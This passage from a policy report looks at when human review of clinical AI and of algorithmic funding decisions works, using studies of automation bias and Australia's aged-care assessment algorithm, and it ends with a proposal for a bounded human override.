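According to EMARKETER, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse. A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez, gives them some support. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models may well widen GPT-4's lead over the physicians. But the written cases already contained the relevant facts, so the trial removed the main advantage of meeting the patient.

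Whether a clinician should review each result depends on whether they have time and can obtain information the software lacks. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the results. It detected 87.2% of those with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. When a specialist would see only the same image as the software, careful testing and monitoring of the software may protect patients better than having a clinician approve every result.

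### Liability for accepting and for refusing

Sánchez explains why the law can make doctors feel at risk whether they follow or reject an AI recommendation. Malpractice law compares a clinician's conduct with customary practice, but using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

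Dismissing a warning can carry more legal risk than accepting it. If the endocrinologist dismisses the thyroid warning and the nodule is cancer, the record will include the software's warning. If she orders an unnecessary biopsy, the patient is less likely to sue, because most people see a biopsy as a precaution. She may therefore accept the warning against her own judgement. Sánchez treats the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

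NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

An employer can reduce the pressure by promising in writing to support staff who follow or reject an output for a sensible recorded reason. When the stakes are high, it can also require equally detailed notes for either choice, so that agreeing with the output doesn't take less work than rejecting it. The contract with the supplier should state who pays when the software is at fault. Some laws also protect staff who override AI, as the later section on legal requirements explains.

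### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The readings had no consequences for patients, and few products in use are wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the effect in practice could be quite different.

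Software can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Ten NHS breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and used a set of cases with unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that people look less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

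Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors inserted, and this group reasoned significantly less well than the other. Sánchez reports that the errors were in three of the six cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

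A warning about the particular answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was seriously wrong in three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light would do harm if it showed green because all the models had made the same mistake.

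Other studies report much lower figures. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists erred by adopting wrong AI advice in only 0.2% of observations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts replaced a correct judgement about a tissue sample with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

These percentages are compatible with the worse results above because they are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. A low percentage may therefore reflect the software's accuracy more than the reviewers' ability to catch its errors. If software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers follow half of those errors, wrong advice misleads them in only 1% of all cases.

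In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI also corrected 29 wrong judgements, but it made 38 right ones wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Chanda and colleagues used two fairer measures in their dermatology study. When physicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. A hospital needs both figures, because someone who always agrees with the software would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

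AI can still improve care overall. Sánchez also describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading workload by 44%. But a buyer who expects a human reviewer to catch nearly all the remaining errors will probably be disappointed.

Asking reviewers whether AI misled them will not settle the matter either. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made when using AI involved its misleading influence, yet the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage whether physicians thought it came from a machine or a human expert. A second reviewer should therefore give an opinion before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

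### Whether the skill to override fades

People who rely on software every day may become worse at working without it, and then worse at noticing its mistakes. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was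 responsible.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate, so it is not clear that they learned anything lasting from the software.

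Both studies can be right. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps under 5 mm, which are easier to overlook. AI had also not helped the experienced doctors in their study, so those doctors had less reason to depend on it. Their results do not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would matter to patients. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but the evidence is too thin to predict how much to expect, especially outside colonoscopy.

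The loss of skill that can come from relying on AI is easy to monitor. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, draw on aviation, where European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. They suggest a minimum amount of practice without AI, simulated AI failures and unannounced breaks from the software. They also want more clinicians to have their own accuracy measured regularly, as already happens for the people who grade images for Britain's diabetic eye screening. Patients can still benefit from the software during a break if it shows its answer after the clinician has recorded hers.

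### A test with known errors

The most direct way to check whether an override works is to give reviewers some outputs known to be wrong. For example, a hospital might give each of two pharmacists 440 proposed doses, 40 of which are wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | First pharmacist | Second pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | All overrides ÷ all outputs | 46 of 440 (10.5%) | 46 of 440 (10.5%) |
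| Error detection | Wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs | 26 of 40 (65%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Mistaken overrides | Correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs | 20 of 400 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Overrides that were right | Wrong outputs overridden ÷ all overrides | 26 of 46 (57%) | 6 of 46 (13%) |

The two pharmacists would look identical on a dashboard that shows only the overall override rate. Someone who overrode 10.5% of outputs at random would catch about four of the 40 errors, so the second pharmacist is barely better than chance. Under the invented values from the section on where to pause, each pause with the first pharmacist avoids 1.3 units of harm and imposes a burden of 0.545 units. With the second, the harm avoided falls to 0.3 and the burden rises to 0.79, so the hospital would do better without her review.

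Forty errors give only a rough estimate. The first pharmacist's true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

The wrong outputs should resemble the software's likely failures, such as a tenfold dose, an old weight or another patient's blood test. Some should be omissions, where the software fails to flag a dangerous dose, because the breast-screening readers did badly on omissions. The wrong outputs should also be rare, because people look harder when they expect mistakes. A test in which one output in 11 is wrong will probably overstate how well reviewers perform if the real rate is one in 50. At one in 50, a test needs 2,000 cases to include 40 errors, which is about 17 days' work at 120 cases a day.

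No planted error may reach a patient. The hospital can use invented patients, mark their cases in a way the reviewer cannot see, and have a separate program block anything she approves for them. She should be told the correct answer right after she responds, and staff should know beforehand that there will be tests, but not when. Cases that depend on seeing the patient, like Hart's, need a simulation with an actor or a mannequin.

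The test should also time each response, from when the output appears until the override takes effect. The slowest tenth of responses matter more than the average because they are the most likely to come too late.

Planted errors show what reviewers can catch, but not how often the software makes errors in real use. Clinicians who know neither the software's proposal nor the reviewer's decision should judge a random sample of real cases to measure this. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because any errors they missed will be among them.

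The hospital should then follow what happens to patients, including those whose treatment an override delayed. Randomly assigning wards or weeks to different arrangements, such as staff working alone and staff working with the software, is better than comparing accepted cases with overridden ones. That comparison would mislead because reviewers tend to override in unusual or sicker patients. If the task is safe enough, a third group could use the software within limits set in advance and check only a sample of its decisions. If patients do equally well in that group, the reviewers' time is probably better used elsewhere.

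Hospitals can use published methods for some of this work. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) is a protocol for measuring automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) demonstrates a procedure for measuring how AI changes people's performance, as a basis for deciding whether to deploy it.

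### Finding alerts that have gone wrong

A high override rate may be caused by a faulty alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such faults at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The team examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

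The team ranked alerts by the number of overrides and plotted each one's frequency over time, looking for points where it at least doubled or halved. They then broke the counts down by hospital, department and job. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff looked at the worst alerts and discussed why people overrode them.

Many of the causes were simple. One alert was for doctors to verify a new patient's medicines, and staff took no action on it 99% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another was for nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but old diagnoses such as depression triggered it, rather than the reason for the admission, and nurses could not act on it within the alert. About half of the interruptions existed at least partly to satisfy regulations, which makes them harder to remove.

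Alerts about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at a single site. The technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. The hospital group had ended universal masking around that time. The alert was interrupting bedside nurses, who thought monitoring isolation was the infection control team's job. The researchers recommended sending it silently to that team instead. They did not report whether this or any other change improved patients' care.

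When a fault stops an alert from firing, staff have nothing to override, so nobody complains. The alert's owner should investigate any sudden drop in how often it fires and regularly test it by entering a fictitious patient who should trigger it.

### Acting on reasons without punishing people

Suppose nurses override the fluid order in a sepsis protocol 60 times in a month. They give "on dialysis" as the reason 25 times, so the protocol needs an exception for dialysis patients. They give "already treated" 15 times, which suggests that the software receives treatment records too late, and "not my patient" eight times, which suggests that alerts go to the wrong people. They choose "other" the remaining 12 times, and someone should ask a few of those nurses what they meant and improve the list of reasons.

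Whoever owns the alert should check some of the reasons nurses give against patients' notes and tell the nurses what changes as a result, because people who never hear back will soon stop giving useful reasons. The owner should review any report that an output nearly harmed someone without waiting for the monthly count.

If managers use the same records to rank staff, the records will stop showing what staff really think of the software. Nurses who are criticised for overriding often will accept more bad outputs, and some who are criticised for rarely overriding will reject a few harmless outputs to improve their figures.

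Individual scores are also unreliable. If a nurse catches 65% of errors in the long run and sees three planted errors in a year, there is a 28% chance that she will catch one or none of them. A manager might then discipline someone who is as good as her colleagues.

Ong and colleagues count "just culture" among the safety ideas that medicine has borrowed from aviation. It means staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, while reckless or dishonest conduct still has consequences. For overrides, a hospital could report results by ward, give individuals their own results privately, and offer practice to anyone who needs it. Inventing reasons or deliberately approving cases without opening them could still have consequences, but the hospital should first check whether the reviewer had an unmanageable number of cases, such as 120.

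The hospital should tell staff from the start that it cannot promise complete secrecy. A patient harmed by a decision is entitled to ask who made it, and a court may demand the record. Each decision belongs in the patient's notes, but the results of planted tests, which involve no real patient, can stay out of personnel files.

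## Overriding decisions about who receives care

Since 1 November 2025, an Australian assessor who thinks software has set someone's home-care funding too low has had no authority to change it. The assessor uses the *Integrated Assessment Tool*, a digital questionnaire whose answers feed two algorithms. One sets the level of funding and the other sets the person's place in the queue. Decisions about home care usually leave weeks, which should be plenty of time for an override, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert may have only minutes to act.

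### From the interview to the funding level

Suppose an 84-year-old widower with Parkinson's disease asks for help at home. An assessor interviews him and fills in the tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), clinical assessors can complete comprehensive assessments, and non-clinical assessors can complete assessments for home support. The tool's questions cover his physical, mental and social needs. If his answers suggest a particular problem, such as incontinence or depression, the assessor can add one or more of 11 established clinical questionnaires.

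Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the funding algorithm uses the answers. It starts with what the widower can do for himself, such as dressing or cooking. It then factors in how well his existing help meets his needs, so a neighbour who brings dinner every day could affect the result. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make his situation more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and help. He may not qualify for ongoing home support, or he may qualify for either the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme or one of eight levels of funding under the newer Support at Home programme.

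Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts funding at A$10,731 a year for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. A one-level mistake changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

The second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long he waits for the money. The wait can matter as much as the level. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for approved help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

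Finally, an *assessment delegate*, a person with legal power to approve care, approves his access to funded services and decides his classification, or level. She formally makes both decisions, but the law requires her to apply criteria set out in the rules, and the department reads those criteria as leaving her no choice about the level of ongoing home support. Her approval is therefore a little like the physician's name on a Utah prescription in the pilot's later phases, which does not show that the physician could have stopped the prescription.

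### What the assessor can still change

Assessors had expected more freedom to change the tool's results. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the results. The department narrowed that discretion in a new edition of its assessment manual, issued the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect. The table combines the released papers with the account in Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

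| Part of the assessment | Can the assessor or delegate change it? |
|---|---|
| The answers, and which clinical questionnaires to use | Yes, using clinical judgement |
| The support plan | Yes, within the limits that the result sets |
| Short-term help: restorative care, end-of-life care, or transition care after hospital | Yes, by overriding the result and giving a reason |
| A permanent or short-term place in a care home | Yes, by overriding the result and giving a reason, if she is not also recommending ongoing home support |
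| Whether the person qualifies for ongoing home support | No |
| The level of ongoing home support | No, not even from level 3 to level 4 |
| The priority category | No |

The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any use outside the guidance with the assessor's employer, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. The software therefore still allowed an assessor to move the widower up a level, but the department did not permit it. The department also ruled out overrides for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate questionnaires instead.

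Two other routes were open. If the assessor had ticked the wrong box, a delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The widower or his registered supporter could also ask the department in writing to review his level within 28 days of receiving the notice. Neither route helps much when every answer is accurate but the result is still wrong, because a reviewer who applies the same rules to the same answers will arrive at the same level.

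The ban also gives a conscientious assessor a reason to enter false answers. If she believes the widower needs level 5 and the tool gives him level 4, she might go back and describe his walking as worse than it is. This would be a hidden override that nobody could check, and it would put false data in the records that the department says it will use to improve the algorithm. Nobody has published a figure for how often this happens.

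### The evidence behind removing the human decision

The department expected staff to ask how anyone would know the algorithm was right. Its prepared answer was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors used clinical judgement when they filled in the tool, and that the department would monitor the results.

Those assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining funding directly. It did not review the modelling. It said its scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to "remove the role of a human decision-maker" in funding decisions, but that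 the possibility of keeping that person was, in its opinion, an important consideration. It advised running such systems for a period without letting them affect anyone's funding.

The trial produced little data from some questionnaires and tests. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not have the problems that call for those questionnaires. Few people completed the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

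The 22,000 assessments could help to build an algorithm, but they could not show that it was safe to forbid people to overrule it. The article in the Hindustan Times describes a stronger test, in which researchers would record what care older people with different needs require and then check whether people who received it did well. According to the article, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need.

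The same article argues that the 11 questionnaires each have an error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. That may be too pessimistic, because independent errors in several measurements can partly cancel out. But if several questionnaires understate the needs of people who hide their difficulties, those errors would add up. Only a comparison with people's actual needs could show which happens.

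Aged Care Guide reports that officials faced questions about this at a Senate hearing, where it emerged that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted providers and consumer advocates before removing the override. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, concluded in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his finding that assessors had no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate.

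Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as writing that the department had failed to grasp, and might still not grasp, "key components of the legal framework it created". He also thought a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This second criticism challenges the department's main reason for banning overrides, which is consistency.

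He said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". An official had rejected that description in an internal email a year earlier, pointing out that independent experts could examine the algorithm. The official acknowledged in the same email that the rules spelled out only the first two layers of the calculation and left out the equations for the compounding factors. Each description is reasonable from the point of view of the person who gave it, because the department could examine the calculation and the widower could not. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the report came out. Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

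He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had wrongly calculated debts for welfare recipients. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department also had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. If assessors fill in the questionnaire badly, the algorithm's results will reflect their mistakes.

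The report made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Anderson also called for a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, stronger audits and a better explanation of people's rights to review. The department noted the main recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. It defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to it. Anderson objected that the department had run those trials and consultations on previous versions of the tool, under the old law.

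The investigation found faults in the law, the oversight and the explanations, but it did not measure the clinical accuracy of the algorithm's results or how often people got a wrong one. In one complaint, a woman with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A single complaint cannot show whether such results are rare, and the report is not evidence that most older Australians have the wrong level of funding.

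### Where the reforms stand

The government has changed parts of the system without restoring the override. In June 2026, new rules gave priority to people with motor neurone disease, as Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported. Everyone with the diagnosis benefits without having to argue their case individually, but the rules don't help people with other illnesses that are progressing just as fast. The government also changed how assessors' errors can be corrected. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) described this change as inadequate.

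The main proposals had reached different stages by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Bill to restore the human override, introduced by the opposition senator Anne Ruston | Senators voted for it by early July, but it had not become law |
| Review route for exceptional circumstances | Announced in October 2026 and expected to begin in January 2027 |
| Independent review of the funding and priority algorithms | Report due in the first half of 2027, for publication and tabling in Parliament |
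| Senate inquiry into Support at Home | Interim report made 19 recommendations; final report due in November 2027 |

The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, which the government controls. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking the bill.

The Senate committee wants the law changed immediately so that a person can intervene at the point of assessment. Someone who has met the widower, seen his stairs and watched him try to stand could then decide his case. The government's route is slower and escalates the case to an official who has only a file to go on. Labor senators, who belong to the governing party, did not comment on the interim recommendations and are waiting for the final report.

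### The case for uniform rules

The department defends uniform rules by saying that the algorithm ensures people with similar characteristics and needs receive the same funding. If assessors decide freely, the widower's level might depend on which assessor he gets. One might give level 5 to nearly everyone who has fallen, while another in the next suburb gives level 4.

Discretion can also favour people who argue well. A retired headteacher whose daughter is a nurse will know which difficulties to mention and will have a letter from a specialist. A man who left school at 14 and is ashamed of needing help may say he is managing fine. A fixed rule gives charming people no advantage, and it protects assessors from pressure from relatives who shout.

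Letting assessors raise levels freely could also increase costs. If they moved 200 people in every 1,000 up by one level, at an average of A$10,000 each a year, the extra A$2 million could instead fund 186 other people at level 1. The assessor cannot see those people waiting in the queue, so sympathy for the person in front of her is a poor guide to what is fair overall.

Each of these arguments has a weakness. An algorithm gives the same result to people with the same recorded answers, even if their lives are very different. Its results can also be consistently wrong, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low. Assessors still have plenty of discretion, because they decide how to record what they see and hear. The persuasive headteacher can influence the answers as easily as she could influence an override, and with less chance that anyone will notice.

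The budget argument is currently weaker than it sounds. According to Head Topics, Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance MP, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited an industry estimate that providers had room for 30,000 more people. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed the underspending on providers responding more slowly than expected. If Rae is right, a higher level may not bring the widower more help straight away. But the shortage would then be of staff and services, and refusing to correct a wrong level does little to solve that. The budget argument would be stronger if the money started to run out.

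None of this shows that assessors would do better than the algorithm. Suppose, hypothetically, that the algorithm gives 100 of every 1,000 people the wrong level. Assessors who can override it freely might correct 60 of those errors but wrongly change 5% of the 900 correct results, or 45. The number of wrong levels would then fall only from 100 to 85. If they still corrected 60 but wrongly changed 8%, the number would rise to 112, making the system less accurate than the algorithm alone.

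If assessors could override only on specific grounds, with evidence, they might correct just 40 of the wrong levels but wrongly change only five correct ones. That would leave 65 people with the wrong level, fewer than under either of the other arrangements. The figures are invented, but they show why limited discretion is worth considering alongside free discretion and none.

### What reviews can and cannot show

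About 800 older people had asked for a review by April 2026. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 of the original decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

The 132 requests that led to a change were 59% of the 224 that reached a result and 24% of all 541 requests. A critic could cite the first figure as the share of decisions that were wrong, while the department could cite the second to show that few requests led to a change. The 215 withdrawals could considerably change how these figures should be read, because someone may withdraw after the department has fixed the problem informally, or because he is too tired to go on. Publishing the reasons for withdrawal would help more than arguing over which percentage to use.

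Neither figure measures how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are not a representative sample. They have to understand the notice, suspect a mistake and write to the department within 28 days. Someone with a determined relative is more likely to manage this than someone with dementia who lives alone. People who receive too much funding have no reason to complain, so reviews reveal only the errors that give people too little.

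An invented example shows how little we can learn from the success rate. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people get a level that is too low. If 10% of them ask for a review, along with 1% of the other 9,000, there are 190 requests. Reviewers who judged every case perfectly would change 100 of the 190 decisions, or 53%.

Now suppose only 200 people get too low a level, but half of them ask for a review because the notices are clearer. If 1% of the other 9,800 also ask, there are 198 requests, and reviewers change the decision in 100 of them, or 51%. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, but the success rate of requests has hardly changed.

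Reviews can still reveal unexpected kinds of mistake. If 30 successful requests all involve Parkinson's disease, for example, somebody should look at how the tool handles it. Anderson criticised the department for making too little use of complaints in this way. To measure how often the algorithm is wrong, the department would need clinicians to reassess a random sample of people, including those who never complained, without knowing the level the algorithm gave them.

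Head Topics reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their Support at Home funding. Many were very old and ill, so some would have died even with the best care available. But the figure shows how many people never received help the government had agreed they needed.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

American courts have already heard cases about similar algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance that states run for people on low incomes. Medicaid also pays for care at home.

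In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a long assessment. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not change the result.

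The litigation exposed mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes, but the courts did not rule on whether the algorithm allocated care accurately. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system. In 2018 a lower court struck down the rule behind the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, so the state might have won with the same algorithm if it had announced it correctly.

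Unlike the Australian investigation, a federal court in Idaho assessed the quality of the tool itself. The state used a formula to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose it, claiming it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the court found the formula unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to due process, which protects people from arbitrary government decisions. The state had built it from a small set of records after discarding most of the data it had collected. The plaintiffs could prove the formula was unreliable only because the court had made the state reveal how it worked.

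### The nH Predict lawsuit

The dispute over nH Predict concerns UnitedHealth, a private insurer. It runs Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the American public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care too early, and that it pressed employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. They also allege a 90% error rate, because insurers or judges reversed about nine in ten appealed denials. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that doctors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria.

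The 90% figure has the same flaw as the Australian review statistics, in a more extreme form. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal, so of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Those results don't show whether the other 9,980 denials were right, so the true error rate could be close to zero or close to 100%. The low rate of appeals is also worrying because a right that so few people use offers very little protection to sick people who have just left hospital.

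In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These claims depend partly on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. They went on to discovery, in which each side must give the other evidence. The ruling made no finding on whether the allegations were true.

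In Australia and Arkansas, assessors had no authority to change the result. UnitedHealth says its clinicians do have that authority, but the families allege that targets made it worthless. If the families are right, restoring the override in Australian law would not be enough. Assessment organisations work under government contracts, and one that fears losing its contract could discourage overrides without forbidding them.

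### A bounded override

An override for care funding should let an assessor correct a result that clearly does not fit the person, without making every decision negotiable. The Ombudsman's second ground, that the result is not in the older person's best interests, is probably too broad. More funding is almost always in someone's interests, so the test would hardly exclude anyone. A test of "exceptional circumstances" could be too narrow. Parkinson's disease is common, and if the tool handles it badly, the widower needs a correction even though his circumstances are not exceptional.

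The following procedure is a proposal, and its time limits and amounts would need testing. It should cover funding and priority, because the right level of care does little good if it arrives ten months late.

1. **Permitted grounds.** The assessor may override if the tool has no question about something that clearly affects the care needed, if the person's condition is likely to get much worse before the help arrives, if the answers describe an unusually good or bad day, or if an unpaid carer is about to stop. Disappointment with the result is not a ground. The assessor has to consider the grounds for everyone, including people who don't ask, so that the override doesn't become a reward for those who know about it.

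2. **Evidence.** She records at least one specific fact and explains why it calls for a different result. For the widower, she might write that his medicine wears off every afternoon, that she visited at 11 am when he could walk, and that at 4 pm he cannot get out of his chair. Her own observation or a neighbour's account should be enough. If the rule required a specialist's letter, it would favour people who can afford one or who live near a hospital.

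3. **Limits and deadlines.** She may raise the level by one, or the priority by one category, within two working days of seeing the result. A bigger change needs a second reviewer's agreement. So does any reduction, and the person should have a chance to respond to a proposed reduction before anyone decides. In an emergency, a senior clinician should be available the same day.

4. **Second review.** A clinician from another organisation decides the bigger changes within five working days, and also checks a random sample of the smaller ones. She reads the answers and the evidence and chooses a level before she sees the one that the assessor proposed. She has to be able to phone the widower. If she rejects the override, he receives her reasons and keeps his right to an ordinary review.

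5. **Interim care.** Nobody loses existing help while a decision is pending. A new applicant starts at once on the level the tool gave him if a place is available, with temporary extra help if he would otherwise be unsafe. If the second reviewer misses her deadline, the assessor's proposed level takes effect until she decides. He does not have to repay anything if she later rejects it. Even at the largest gap between levels, two weeks of extra funding comes to about A$770, which is small compared with the cost of a broken hip.

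6. **Publication.** Every three months, the department publishes the number of overrides by ground, direction, region and assessment organisation, along with how long they took and how often second reviewers disagreed. It should also compare groups such as First Nations people and people who needed an interpreter, leaving out any count small enough to identify someone. The figures should not affect an organisation's contract or an assessor's appraisal, though the department should still investigate invented evidence.

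Publication also lets the department reduce overrides without forbidding them. If assessors override 300 results in three months because the tool misses people whose Parkinson's medicine wears off, the tool needs a question about this. Adding one helps everyone with the same problem, including people whose assessors never noticed it.

The hardest part is deciding what to do if overrides are expensive. A fixed quota would be easy to budget for, but once it ran out, people would be refused overrides that others with the same evidence had received a day earlier. It would be fairer to set an expected cost and investigate if spending goes over it. The investigators might find that one organisation is too generous and needs retraining, or that the algorithm gives too many people too little. In the second case, the government may have to find more money or lower the funding for each level. It should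 make that choice openly rather than leave it to individual assessors, because ministers can be questioned about it in Parliament.

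## Meeting the legal requirements for human control

An override for care funding may be good policy, but whether the law requires one depends on what the software is for and where it is used. A hospital in France, a council in England and an insurer in California could use similar software but have very different legal duties. Some of the best-known rules do not apply yet.

### Finding the duties that apply

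Anyone who builds, buys or runs a system can find its main duties in six steps:

1. **Identify the product.** It may be a medical device, a machine such as a lifting robot, or an administrative tool that sorts applications. Different laws cover each.

2. **Read its intended use.** Regulators mostly classify software by the purpose its maker states in the instructions and marketing, not by how advanced it is.

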